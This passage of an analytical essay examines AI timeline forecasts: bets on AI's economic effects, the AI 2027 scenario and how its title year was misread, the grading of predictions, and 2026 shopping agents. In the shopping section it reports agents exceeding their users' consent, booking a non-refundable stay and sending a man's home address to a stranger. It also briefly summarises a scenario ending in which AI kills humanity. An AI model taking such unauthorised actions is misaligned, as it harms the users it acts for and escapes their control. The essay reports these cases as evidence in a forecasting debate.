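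The odds match the forecast, but they are for a different event. Alexander had also estimated what he calls the diffusion gap, the time between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than three years and a 50% chance that it would take less than ten. Another reader multiplied the 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and the 25% chance of a gap under three years to get about a 6% chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by 2030. This leaves out other routes, such as AGI in 2028 followed by very fast adoption, and it assumes that early AGI would not make adoption faster. Still, the chance of a collapse as early as 2027 must be much smaller than 25%.

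If Alexander gives a collapse a 1% chance, he would expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $3,000 = $960 on the reader's bet, so he could refuse it without contradicting his forecast. A bystander would also learn almost nothing from the result. If a sceptic gives a collapse a 0.1% chance and it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is 99.9/99, or about 1.01.

The reader's better argument was that if AI takes over half of these jobs within ten years, or about 5% a year, employment should start to fall in 2027 or 2028. Others answered that companies might adopt AI slowly and then all at once. They also doubted that employment would have to fall, because the 10% of work that AI couldn't do might become more valuable and need more people. Someone, apparently Alexander himself, replied that AI was already writing over 90% of code and the job market for programmers had barely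 changed. A recession could also destroy jobs, so to distinguish its effects from AI's, one reader suggested checking whether unemployment and productivity were rising together.

A fair bet on Alexander's whole forecast would run into the 2030s, when, in his most likely scenario, AI automates more than half of jobs. The reader thought a distant end date was impractical. A bet only on what AI can do could end sooner, but someone would have to test AI on a representative sample of jobs, as in forecaster A's office trial.

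Other people have tried to write economic bets with fewer loopholes. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen quotes a wager by someone called Freddie, who wins only if several conditions all hold in February 2029. These include that American unemployment is no higher than 18%, that no official category of occupations has lost half its jobs, and that productivity growth has not exceeded 8% in any year. zeshen would take Freddie's side on everything except the occupations, since some categories are so small that one might easily halve, and Freddie could then lose despite being right about the economy.

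Remmelt and Marcus had a similar difficulty in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Their bet depends on company revenues, including whether Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion before the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning. Marcus gave him about 4%, mostly for accidents unrelated to their disagreement, such as a fraud that brought down one of the companies. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $89 billion, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

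### Collecting after the world has changed

As soon as Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet, readers pointed out another problem with betting on transformative AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, has little use for money that arrives afterwards. Even a taker certain to win the 2030 version would have locked up $1,500 for nearly eight years to gain $500, a return of less than 4% a year. Few people took the bet. One reader wondered whether users really believed in the short timelines they talked about, but the poor return explains the low uptake equally well.

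One solution is to pay the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky money up front, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. In another bet, a sceptic sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, on behalf of Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and would probably mean doom. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. These bets are loans that the borrower expects never to repay. The lender has to trust the borrower to have the money later, and the borrower may get better terms from a bank. Kokotajlo said in 2020 that he would be better off with an ordinary low-interest loan.

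In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, kokotajlod (2020) then looked for prizes that would keep their value. He suggested paying someone with longer timelines now, in return for a promise to admit publicly that he was right and give him a platform if they later came to agree with him. He would also pay for two hours of conversation about their reasons. Besiroglu responded by proposing a chain of two-year contracts, so that neither side had to wait until the end.

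A bet on an economic boom is easier to collect than a bet on a disaster, but its odds are still hard to interpret. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per head grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak. At 4:1, the bet looks worthwhile to anyone who gives such growth more than a 20% chance. But MacAskill's side would collect during the boom, when they might already be rich. If a dollar would then be worth half as much to them as it is now, they would need to give such growth more than a 33% chance.

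Some people bet mainly to show that they are serious. Helm-Burger said that the sum would hardly affect his life and that he wanted to convince people he meant what he said. *A bet for Samo Burja* offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, to be settled by a Metaculus question. Taken literally, those odds make sense only for someone at least 91% sure, but the bettor explained that they couldn't afford a large bet and had chosen 10:1 to make a small one interesting.

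## AI 2027, a scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and is far beyond human ability by the end of that year. The year in the title can make the authors look surer of the date than they were. Kokotajlo's median was a year later and Lifland's was about four years later, but many readers took 2027 as the date the authors expected. When newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had pushed back their date for the end of the world, several were comparing the year in the title with a median.

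### The story and its authors' medians

Kokotajlo's 2021 story ended at the close of 2026, and he saw *AI 2027* as partly keeping a promise to finish it. His co-authors were Scott Alexander, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. To avoid singling out a real firm, they invented an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival called DeepCent.

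| When | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a meal or add up a budget, but are unreliable. Coding agents start to change programming. |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain has Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research. |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 automates routine coding, and works like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. |
| Mid-2026 | The Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring computing power. |
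| End of 2026 | AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast. The leading company has yearly revenue of $55 billion and is worth $2.5 trillion. |
| 2027 | AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. |

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AI kills everyone a few years later to make room for solar panels and data centres. AI 2027 adds a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

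AI Futures Project has published the history of two of the authors' medians. On 3 April 2025, when the scenario came out, they were:

| Forecaster | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI, or the "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI | 2028 |
| Lifland | A superhuman coder: AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply | 2030 |
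| Lifland | AGI: AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2031 |

The two versions of the group's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. Lifland chose a later date because the model might contain mistakes or leave something out.

*Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it. He also said that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to argue about, even if each is unlikely. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. A scenario as detailed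 as AI 2027 was therefore unlikely to come true in full, whatever year was in its title.

### How a likely year became a prophecy

AI 2027's introduction described the scenario as one of many possible futures and as the authors' "best guess", and gave "predictive accuracy" as their goal. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, a paragraph appeared explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

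By then the misreading had reached the White House. Kokotajlo had written that month that his forecast was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, said in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that its co-creator had abandoned its date. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, felt misled, and added that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two years later since April, but a median around 2030 still means roughly even odds of AGI by then, which is far from Marcus's statement that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term.

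In January 2026 the Hungarian news site Qubit went further. Its article *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* ("AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed") reported that Kokotajlo had predicted AI's peak in 2027 and human extinction a few years later. It also joked that his new estimates no longer included a separate date for extinction. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 was more careful. Its article *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which retold a *Guardian* article, said that 2027 had been the "most likely" estimate, that other team members had later dates, and that the group had moved its estimate for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s.

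The newspapers that reported a delay compared an old mode with new medians. A journalist who quoted forecaster A's mode of 2028 in January and her median of 2030 in June would likewise report a two-year delay, even though A had not changed her mind. The newspapers were right about the direction, however, because Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035. Their group admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied that its article contained an error.

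Sympathetic readers also took the story as a forecast. One summarised it as predicting a strong chance that all humans would effectively be dead in six years, and agreed. A LessWrong user thought it reflected the default predictions of certain well-informed circles, and another cited it as evidence that some of the most prominent voices in AI safety had very short timelines. Both LessWrong users may have been right about those groups, but the median year for the singularity in the latest LessWrong census was 2040, so anyone who inferred the site's median from the title would have been about 13 years too early.

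### Why the authors chose 2027

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when the team began the first draft in January 2024. By the time he moved his median to 2028, the draft was nearly finished, and changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland has said that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee. Lifland later thought it might have been reasonable to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. He didn't think it was dishonest to use a modal year if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the team was open about it.

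The team ran a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions had persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. He now thinks only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than "AI 2027". The web address proposed for that title, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year.

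Yudkowsky later said that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo answered that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another name if he had objected before the launch. Another critic thought the title would make little difference, because few people would mind the date if AI progress was dramatic by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped if it wasn't.

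The critics are right that most people who hear of a forecast never read its footnotes. An author who puts one year in the title chooses the number those people will remember. AI 2027 discloses its uncertainty, which answers the charge of dishonesty, but people who saw only the title could not tell whether 2027 was a mode or a median.

Still, if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, that would be much weaker evidence against the forecast than headlines will probably suggest. Suppose AI 2027 gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that year, and a sceptic gave 2%. The likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour would then be 98/80, or about 1.2.

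### The automated coder

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model and changed its coding milestone from the superhuman coder to the automated coder. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This standard is somewhat weaker, because a company could prefer AI alone to humans alone while its best engineers were still better at some tasks. A forecast for the automated coder should therefore be earlier, so comparing it directly with an older forecast for the superhuman coder understates any shift to later dates.

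The new milestone depends on which of two extremes a company would choose. No company is likely to face that choice, so an outsider would have to infer the answer. Even someone who could see the future would also need to know whether the company may hire new engineers later and how much the AI costs.

On 2 April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including METR's updated set of tasks and new results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Partly because of these data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

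Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He said he did this because Opus 4.6 was impressive, a judgment that readers can't check the way they can check METR's measurements.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much each change mattered. Suppose that the 80% horizon starts at one hour, that a working year has 2,000 hours, and that the doubling time stays constant:

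| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 11.0 | 44 months |

The faster doubling brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement by another six. The group's model allows growth to speed up, so its dates are earlier than these. Lifland's median is a better check, because it moved about as much as Kokotajlo's even though the group reports no change in the horizon Lifland required. Most of Kokotajlo's revision therefore probably came from the data and his reading of the trend.

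Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by two years. The AI Futures Project attributes much of this to "a pure vibes-level difference". When Kokotajlo extrapolates recent progress in coding agents, an automated coder in 2027 or 2028 feels right to him, but Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. This makes the choice between one year and three look even less secure. The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. The method subtracts one because an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference.

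Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This date is sensitive to the starting uplift. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029. Anthropic's staff, who may overrate their own product, reported an average of 4, which moves it to autumn 2027.

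All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his figures for it.

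Overall, the August medians were only slightly earlier than those of April. The group's November forecast was again close to the year in the title, though it was conditional and for a different event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz worried that some people were now overreacting and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### Grading reality by its pace

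AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) tests the group's own scenario by estimating how fast the world is moving compared with the story, which avoids an all-or-nothing verdict on 2027. A grade of 100% means that a quantity is on schedule, and 50% means that it is moving half as fast as in the scenario. The combined grade for 2025, as of February 2026, was about 65%.

The leading company's valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, about six months after publication, so on this calculation the actual pace was 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's.

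OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 points instead of 13, which is about 19% of the predicted pace if the expected rise was steady.

The group first summarises the grades within each category, such as computing power, and then combines the category results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so averaging all the predictions directly would give that category more weight. For example, suppose those seven each had a grade of 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, each had 50%. The average over predictions would be (7 × 100 + 8 × 50) / 15 = 73%, while the average over categories would be (100 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 60%. With the real grades,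 the category method gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the category method because it did not want computing power to dominate, which is sensible, and it published the higher figures too.

A grade can then be turned into dates. In the scenario, the run from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by the pace gives:

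| Pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | End of 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 50% | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| 25% | Spring 2032 | Spring 2036 |

The calculation assumes a constant pace, but the group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. After allowing for this, its model converted the 65% figure into a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

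In July 2026 the group said that the figure was more like 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. The higher figures don't necessarily show an acceleration, because the grading had also changed. The August assessment left out old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly gone well. It also left out DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data. The range depended on which measures the group included and how it combined them. Averaging the individual predictions in February would already have given a grade within the August range.

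The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was much lower than the others. The blog Second Thoughts reported it as 17%, and a reply from the authors' side explained that this figure was about the pace of change, not the size of the speed-up. The authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. AI Futures Project says that METR's study, which found that AI had slowed some programmers down, was not yet out at the time.

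An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce such a low grade. Suppose the scenario had the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.5 over a period, and the group now believes it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from the original starting point, the gain is 0.05 of an expected 0.30, or 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it is 0.20, or 67%. The higher grade is a better measure of the current pace of change, because the lower one also penalises the group's mistake about the starting point.

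### What would have counted as failure

AI 2027 fixed its predictions in April 2025, so its authors could not adjust them later. But they spelled out the grading method when they published the first grades, and they set no percentage that would count as failure. They judge whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely". If events are on track, they estimate the speed and shift their forecast. This is a reasonable way to revise a forecast but a weak way to test it, because even if events moved at 25% of the scenario's pace, the authors could still say that they had told the right story and that superintelligence would arrive in 2036.

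Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians would have been natural thresholds for the grades. For the intelligence explosion to start in mid-2028, as Kokotajlo's median implied, events had to move at roughly 55–60% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2030 for the superhuman coder implied about 37%. A grade of 65% therefore means that 2025 went slightly faster than Kokotajlo's median required and much faster than Lifland's. Yet during 2025 both men moved their medians to later dates, which shows that they were relying on more than the grades.

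A good grade also favours one forecast over another only if the two predicted different results. Barnett said in 2025 that he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029, although he did not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. On his view, high grades in 2025 and 2026 are to be expected, so they don't favour Kokotajlo's forecast over his. The 2022 argument had the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project guessed in February that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to say with high confidence whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

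An outside grader could fix the weights before seeing the results and keep every prediction on the list, but would still have to decide which prediction about time horizons to grade. METR's measurements moved at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve the group had published on its graph, which contained an error. An outsider might well choose the published curve, since that is the one readers saw. If horizons were one of five equally weighted categories, the choice would change the overall grade by almost eight points.

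Some of the scenario's misses don't show up in the averages. As far as the authors could tell, the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", had not come true by August. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that the scenario gave OpenBrain. Their biggest quantitative error was on public concern, where the survey they had chosen as a measure showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may be right, but an outside grader should count the miss and use any new measure only for later predictions.

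Naam would also replace the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the scenario's curve with OpenAI's figures for real tasks inside the company. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle there at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the scenario predicted. These figures are much closer than benchmarks to the work the scenario describes, but they cover four months at one company.

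The speed-up of AI research may be the best quantity to grade at the end of 2026, because the rest of the scenario depends on it. The scenario's figure is 1.9. Lifland and colleagues inferred 1.7 in November, which would be close to schedule if the two figures measure the same thing. But METR's range is 1.3 to 3, so actual progress could be well behind the scenario or well ahead of it.

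## Scoring the 2022 argument at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo set 2026 as the deadline for the commenter's claim to come true, and that year is almost over. His 2021 story has held up well, and most of the commenter's doubts about AI's future abilities have proved wrong. The commenter was closer to the truth about people's reluctance to let AI act without asking them, and about how little AI would change most businesses. Several verdicts depend on which of two reasonable readings a judge chooses.

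### What the 2021 story predicted

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote each year as his best guess at what would follow from the year before. A LessWrong post, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. In 2026 Kokotajlo went through the whole story in an interview with Clara Collier for Asterisk.

| Year | Some of what happens in the story | Grade |
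|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Several companies have large models trained on images as well as text. Chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them anyway. | 7 of 9 predictions completely right |
| 2023 | The largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year. Most new apps don't work yet. | 5 of 10 completely right |
| 2024 | Companies stop training much larger models. The hype fades, the chip shortage eases and AI propaganda spreads. | 7 of 16 completely right |
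| 2025 | Companies make models run for longer before they answer. AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts do. | Right about AI agents, wrong about how companies would train them |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. The internet splits into camps with their own propaganda. | Right about assistants and chatbots, wrong about propaganda |

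The post rates 19 of the 35 predictions (54%) as completely right. Its yearly figures add up to nine partly right and seven wrong, although its totals row lists eight and six. The share rated completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, which is unsurprising because each year of the story builds on the last.

A score of 54% is hard to interpret because some predictions were much easier than others. One was that the hype would be building in 2022, while another specified how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. The grader therefore also rated each prediction's difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend behind it, and multiplied that by a score of 0 to 2 for correctness. The average was 3.37 out of 10. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 2.50 in an earlier study, but they were made an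 average of 36 years ahead, so the grader calls the comparison somewhat unfair. The exercise took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

The graders also disagree. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists one prediction, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, among the story's most impressive. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with her. Both verdicts are possible because "substantially" is vague.

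His prediction for 2025 may be the best in the story. In 2021 he expected companies to lose interest in making models larger and to work on running them for longer, with notes to themselves and several parts checking one another. This is close to how AI agents now work. He wrongly expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead. He also told Asterisk that he should have done more arithmetic on the video-game companion, since processing a game's images is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

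None of the graders was fully independent. Kokotajlo graded his own work, and the 2025 grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who was already working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then named exceptions, including US limits on chip exports, which came in 2022 rather than 2024. Alexander was launching *AI 2027*, which he had co-written with Kokotajlo. Still, both of them count the propaganda, a large part of the 2022 story, as a miss.

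Even a perfect grade would not settle the 2022 argument, because the commenter had said they roughly agreed with the story. Only the predictions on which the two sides differed can be evidence for either side.

### Kokotajlo's predictions in the thread

Both of them wrote quickly, so their words can be read in more than one way. In the tables below, the strict reading is the most that a prediction could reasonably mean, and the lenient reading is the least.

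| Kokotajlo's prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 an AI can order a USB stick | Failed: shoppers could not rely on it | Held: an AI could sometimes do it |
| By 2024 AI is useful for some fairly autonomous work | Failed: people had to check and finish the work | Held: AI completed some jobs alone |
| AI assistants find large paying audiences | Unproven for the shopping assistant, failed for the video-game companion | Held: ChatGPT has nearly 100 million paying users |
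| If 2026 resembles the story, AGI is very near | Not yet due | Held: he does now say so |

Kokotajlo wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that he expected the USB stick order "to work fine by 2024". In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, so an AI that might manage such an order existed before the deadline. But "work fine" suggests a service ordinary shoppers could rely on, and that took longer. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). By November 2026, shoppers were placing real orders through agents from several companies. On that stricter reading, Kokotajlo was right that AI would be able to place the order, but his date was at least a year too early.

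AI shopping agents still made many mistakes in 2026. That autumn the payment company Visa told 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and sent each on 15 shopping trips. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask questions such as whether the television had to work with video games. Buying a USB stick takes much less judgement, so the agents would probably have done better at that.

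Kokotajlo predicted, without confidence, that AI would be useful for "some fairly autonomous things" by 2024. By the end of that year, AI could solve more than half of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified without human help. That satisfies the lenient reading of his prediction. The strict reading requires work that people could use without changes, and METR's 2025 trial counts against it, since none of the four submissions METR reviewed was ready to use. The commenter had doubted that such tools would be effective at any task on their own. One useful task is enough to refute that, so Kokotajlo was more accurate on this point, even if his own prediction only just held.

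He had asked the commenter whether they were predicting that no such chatbot would have more than 100,000 daily paying users. By "such chatbot" he meant the shopping assistant and the video-game companion in his story. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users by the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr, and if only 1% of them used it on a given day, that would still be nearly ten times his threshold. But most of them are paying for something broader than either product in the story. Muse, a Meta agent that can shop, had more than 10 million active users in November, according to ENTER.CO's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026), but it is free. A judge who counts only paid shopping assistants has little evidence that one passed the threshold.

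Kokotajlo's last prediction was partly about himself. He wrote that if 2026 looked more or less like his story, he would be saying that AGI was very near. He did so in November, when he joined the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The events of 2026 can't settle whether he is right.

### The commenter's predictions

The commenter's three predictions contain at least five separate claims, and they did not fare equally well.

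| The commenter's prediction | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not manage tasks that need a long attention span | Failed | Failed |
| AI will not trade off several complicated objectives | Failed: shopping agents often do | Held: the main services don't offer the unsupervised laptop buyer |
| Nobody will use AI unsupervised where correctness matters | Failed: Amazon's assistant can buy without asking again | Held for shopping: people still decide what agents may buy |
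| Applications will stay in a "twilight of almost working" | Failed: chatbots and coding tools are in daily use | Held only for agents that buy things |
| The economic impact will remain small | Failed, if measured by AI companies' revenue | Held, if measured by most firms' profits |

The 2022 argument failed most clearly on long tasks. In the MirrorCode benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours and finished a programming job that would take a person weeks. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of the programming tool Bun, described how AI had ported Bun with one engineer supervising.

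Kokotajlo asked in 2022 whether a long attention span meant 1,000 forward passes or a million. A model that wrote 20 words or parts of words a second for 14 hours would need 14 × 3,600 × 20, or about a million, forward passes. The prediction that AI would not be capable of such tasks made no exception for programming, though the commenter could point out that an engineer watched over the Bun port and that programming is unusually easy for a computer to check.

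The commenter's own example is a much better test than the general phrase about several objectives at once. In it, an AI with access to someone's bank account replaces their laptop, unsupervised, whenever a good enough new one comes out. Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026), a Hungarian report on shopping agents, describes services that each do part of this job. A Polish report, Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026), adds Walmart's plans.

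| Service | What the AI can do | What the person must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Alexa for Shopping | Watch a product's price and buy it automatically | Choose the product and the price |
| Google's Universal Cart | Watch prices and stock at several shops | Decide when to buy |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Find a product and pay for it | Approve every purchase |
| Walmart's Agent Profiles, as announced in October 2026 | Buy through a separate profile on the customer's account | Approve every purchase, or set a spending limit |

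Amazon's service can wait for months and spend money without asking again, but it doesn't judge whether a new laptop is enough of an improvement on the old one. ChatGPT can give an opinion on that, but needs permission to pay. Walmart's plan comes closest, because a customer could let an agent choose and buy within a limit. Walmart's example limits were $50, $100 and $200, which are too low for most laptops, and the company said it might ask for approval even for purchases below the limit.

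The commenter was therefore right about the services on offer, but may have been wrong about the agents' ability. In Visa's test, the agents had to weigh a shopper's different needs, and according to Infostart the best of them failed in almost a fifth of the trials. If "will not manage" means "cannot do it", the prediction failed, because the best agents usually succeeded. If it means "cannot do it well enough for someone to stop watching", the prediction probably held, since few people would accept the wrong laptop one time in five.

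### What agents may buy without approval

The same problem is worse for the prediction about unsupervised use. Amazon's automatic purchase is unsupervised, involves real money and can go wrong, which on a strict reading refutes the commenter's prediction. But the commenter made an exception for systems with a very constrained set of actions, and buying one product at one price fits that exception quite well.

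Most companies have kept a person in charge of the payment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced in November that every purchase would require a security check and that the service would at first be limited to American subscribers on the Pro plan. Users confirm with a fingerprint or face scan, and Muse works similarly, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI plans to let users set limits within which an agent can buy more independently, so this evidence may soon be out of date.

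Agents have sometimes done things their users didn't want. KPBS's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) mentions users whose agents booked a hotel or gave out their home address without consent. In one case in Infostart, Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee. In another, a stranger arrived at a Toronto man's home late in the evening after Muse had sent his address to a buyer. Meta replied that the man had authorised Muse to send messages for him. These cases count against the commenter's prediction that nobody would ever give AI so much freedom, but they support the commenter's reason, that a single mistake can have serious consequences.

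Shops and banks have their own reasons to refuse AI agents. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Amazon blocked Muse in September, that Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy, and that JPMorgan Chase restricts outside agents on its customers' accounts. It is also unclear who pays for an agent's mistakes. American Express covers some, while Best Buy's terms make the customer responsible. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it earned more than $68 billion last year from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages. A shop that blocks every agent would block even a perfect one, so part of the commenter's success is weak evidence of what AI can do.

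Their other example, an AI that orders all the materials for a factory, has not been judged. Evidence about televisions and hair appliances is irrelevant to it, and nobody in the thread said how many factories would have to do this for the prediction to fail.

### Whether the economic impact was small

The commenter expected think pieces and "isolated, splashy examples" rather than applications that people really used. Shopping agents nearly fit this description. TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* describes an agent paying for pizzas directly from a bank account, a first in Britain. Ordinary shoppers mostly did not use agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had handled $40 billion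 of payments over the same period a year earlier, 2,000 times as much.

That comparison makes the agents look somewhat less important than they are, because Link carries only part of the agent purchases that pass through Stripe. Other measures are also low, though:

- The consulting firm Bain estimates that agents made 0.4% of the world's online purchases and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).
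- The software company Salesforce says that about 8% of shoppers have ever let an agent buy something for them, as KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* reports.
- In a survey by the National Retail Federation, an American trade body, 45% of AI users said nothing would persuade them to let it do their shopping.

Growth from this small base was fast. On Black Friday, agent purchases through Link were 36% higher than on their previous best day, and merchants on Shopify, which hosts online shops, received 6.6 times as many orders from AI channels as the year before. Stripe's chief economist called agent shopping a three-month-old technology. The commenter's prediction covered the years to 2026, so a boom in 2027 would not make it wrong.

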